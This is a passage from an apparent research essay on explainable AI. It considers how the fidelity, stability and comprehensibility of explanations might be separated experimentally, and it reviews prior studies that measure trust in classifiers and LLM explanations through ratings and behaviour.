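| | Understanding | 0.2 | 0 |
| Technical codes to plain wording | Fidelity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| | Stability | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| | Understanding | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Fidelity, stability and comprehensibility can be three separate constructs even if there is some spillover between them. People who can't understand an explanation can hardly judge whether it is true. Plain wording makes it easier to notice that a reason is false or has changed, so it should increase the effect of fidelity on fidelity ratings and of stability on stability ratings.

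The behavioural tests help show whether the questionnaire is the problem. Suppose plain wording raises all three ratings equally, but when asked whether the reasons changed, only people who saw them change say yes. Participants can then evidently distinguish stability from clarity, but a halo effect is hiding this in their ratings.

High fidelity with low stability is the hardest combination to create. If an output has only one correct explanation, an explainer can't change its explanation between runs and be right every time. Each of the two lenders has two reasons for refusal that are sufficient on their own, so an explainer can give different reasons on different runs and still be right. Participants in the stable and unstable conditions also see the same reasons equally often, so neither group gets more information about the lender. But those in the stable condition may wrongly conclude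 that the lender refused the two applicants for different reasons.

Large neural networks are also hard to explain both faithfully and briefly. The lenders' rules fit in a sentence, so results from this study might not apply to explanations of more complex models. The study could not show how often fidelity, stability and comprehensibility occur together in practice, because the researchers would have made them independent.

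### Studies that come close

The experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues has several of these features. It varied fidelity, showed each participant 15 tweets, and measured both ratings and behaviour. The faithful explanations highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier, and the unfaithful ones highlighted four random words. To check the difference in fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the classifier only the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier repeated its original label 98 per cent of the time with the faithful explanations and 74 per cent of the time with the random ones.

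For the medium-accuracy classifier, replacing faithful explanations with random ones lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2 and perceived understanding from 3.8 to 2.9. This looks like what the one-construct view predicts, but both ratings could have fallen for separate reasons. Besides being less faithful, random words are harder to make sense of and follow no consistent pattern from tweet to tweet.

For the most accurate classifier, people's trust ratings did not match their behaviour. People who saw no explanation reported the most trust, 3.0 compared with 2.7 for the other two groups. But they changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in only 6 per cent of opportunities, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw faithful explanations. This evidence is weak because the classifier was 97 per cent accurate, so each person had about one such opportunity, and Papenmeier and colleagues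 call the behavioural results ambiguous.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared strong, spurious and random explanations of a model that predicted people's ages. Participants rated them 5.37, 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7 on average. However, faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust, which the study measured by how close participants' guesses were to the model's. This could mean that participants noticed the faults but didn't act on them. The study may also have been too imprecise to detect an effect, since its results are compatible with random explanations moving participants' guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's predictions.

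Other experiments vary the presentation or content of explanations. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) added different amounts of persuasive material to explanations of the same discriminatory model. It measured agreement with the model, collected questionnaire ratings, and examined whether people noticed the discrimination. But one of the additions was a set of accuracy statistics, which give readers new information as well as making the explanation look more impressive.

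*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between visual, rule-based and verbal explanations among 213 people. Having an explanation raised ratings of the system's reliability compared with having none, but did not consistently raise ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was. If participants had based all their answers on a single impression, both ratings should have risen.

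*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) scored people's judgements instead of their ratings. An AI system was right half the time, and its explanations gave either only the merits of an answer or both its merits and its faults. From the published percentages, we calculate:

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Merits only | 58% | 74% |
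| Merits and faults | 47% | 68% |

Giving people the faults made them more sceptical of every answer, especially the wrong ones. A questionnaire about trust could not have distinguished general scepticism from better judgement. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 25 people.

Repeated exposure is the least common feature. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) asked people about a machine that was learning a simple rule, to test whether its explanations and their consistency over time affected trust. It concludes that the explanations affected trust appropriately, with trust falling when people saw the machine behave wrongly. But when a machine is still learning, its explanations usually change because they are becoming more or less correct. To isolate the effect of stability, the study would have needed explanations that changed while remaining correct.
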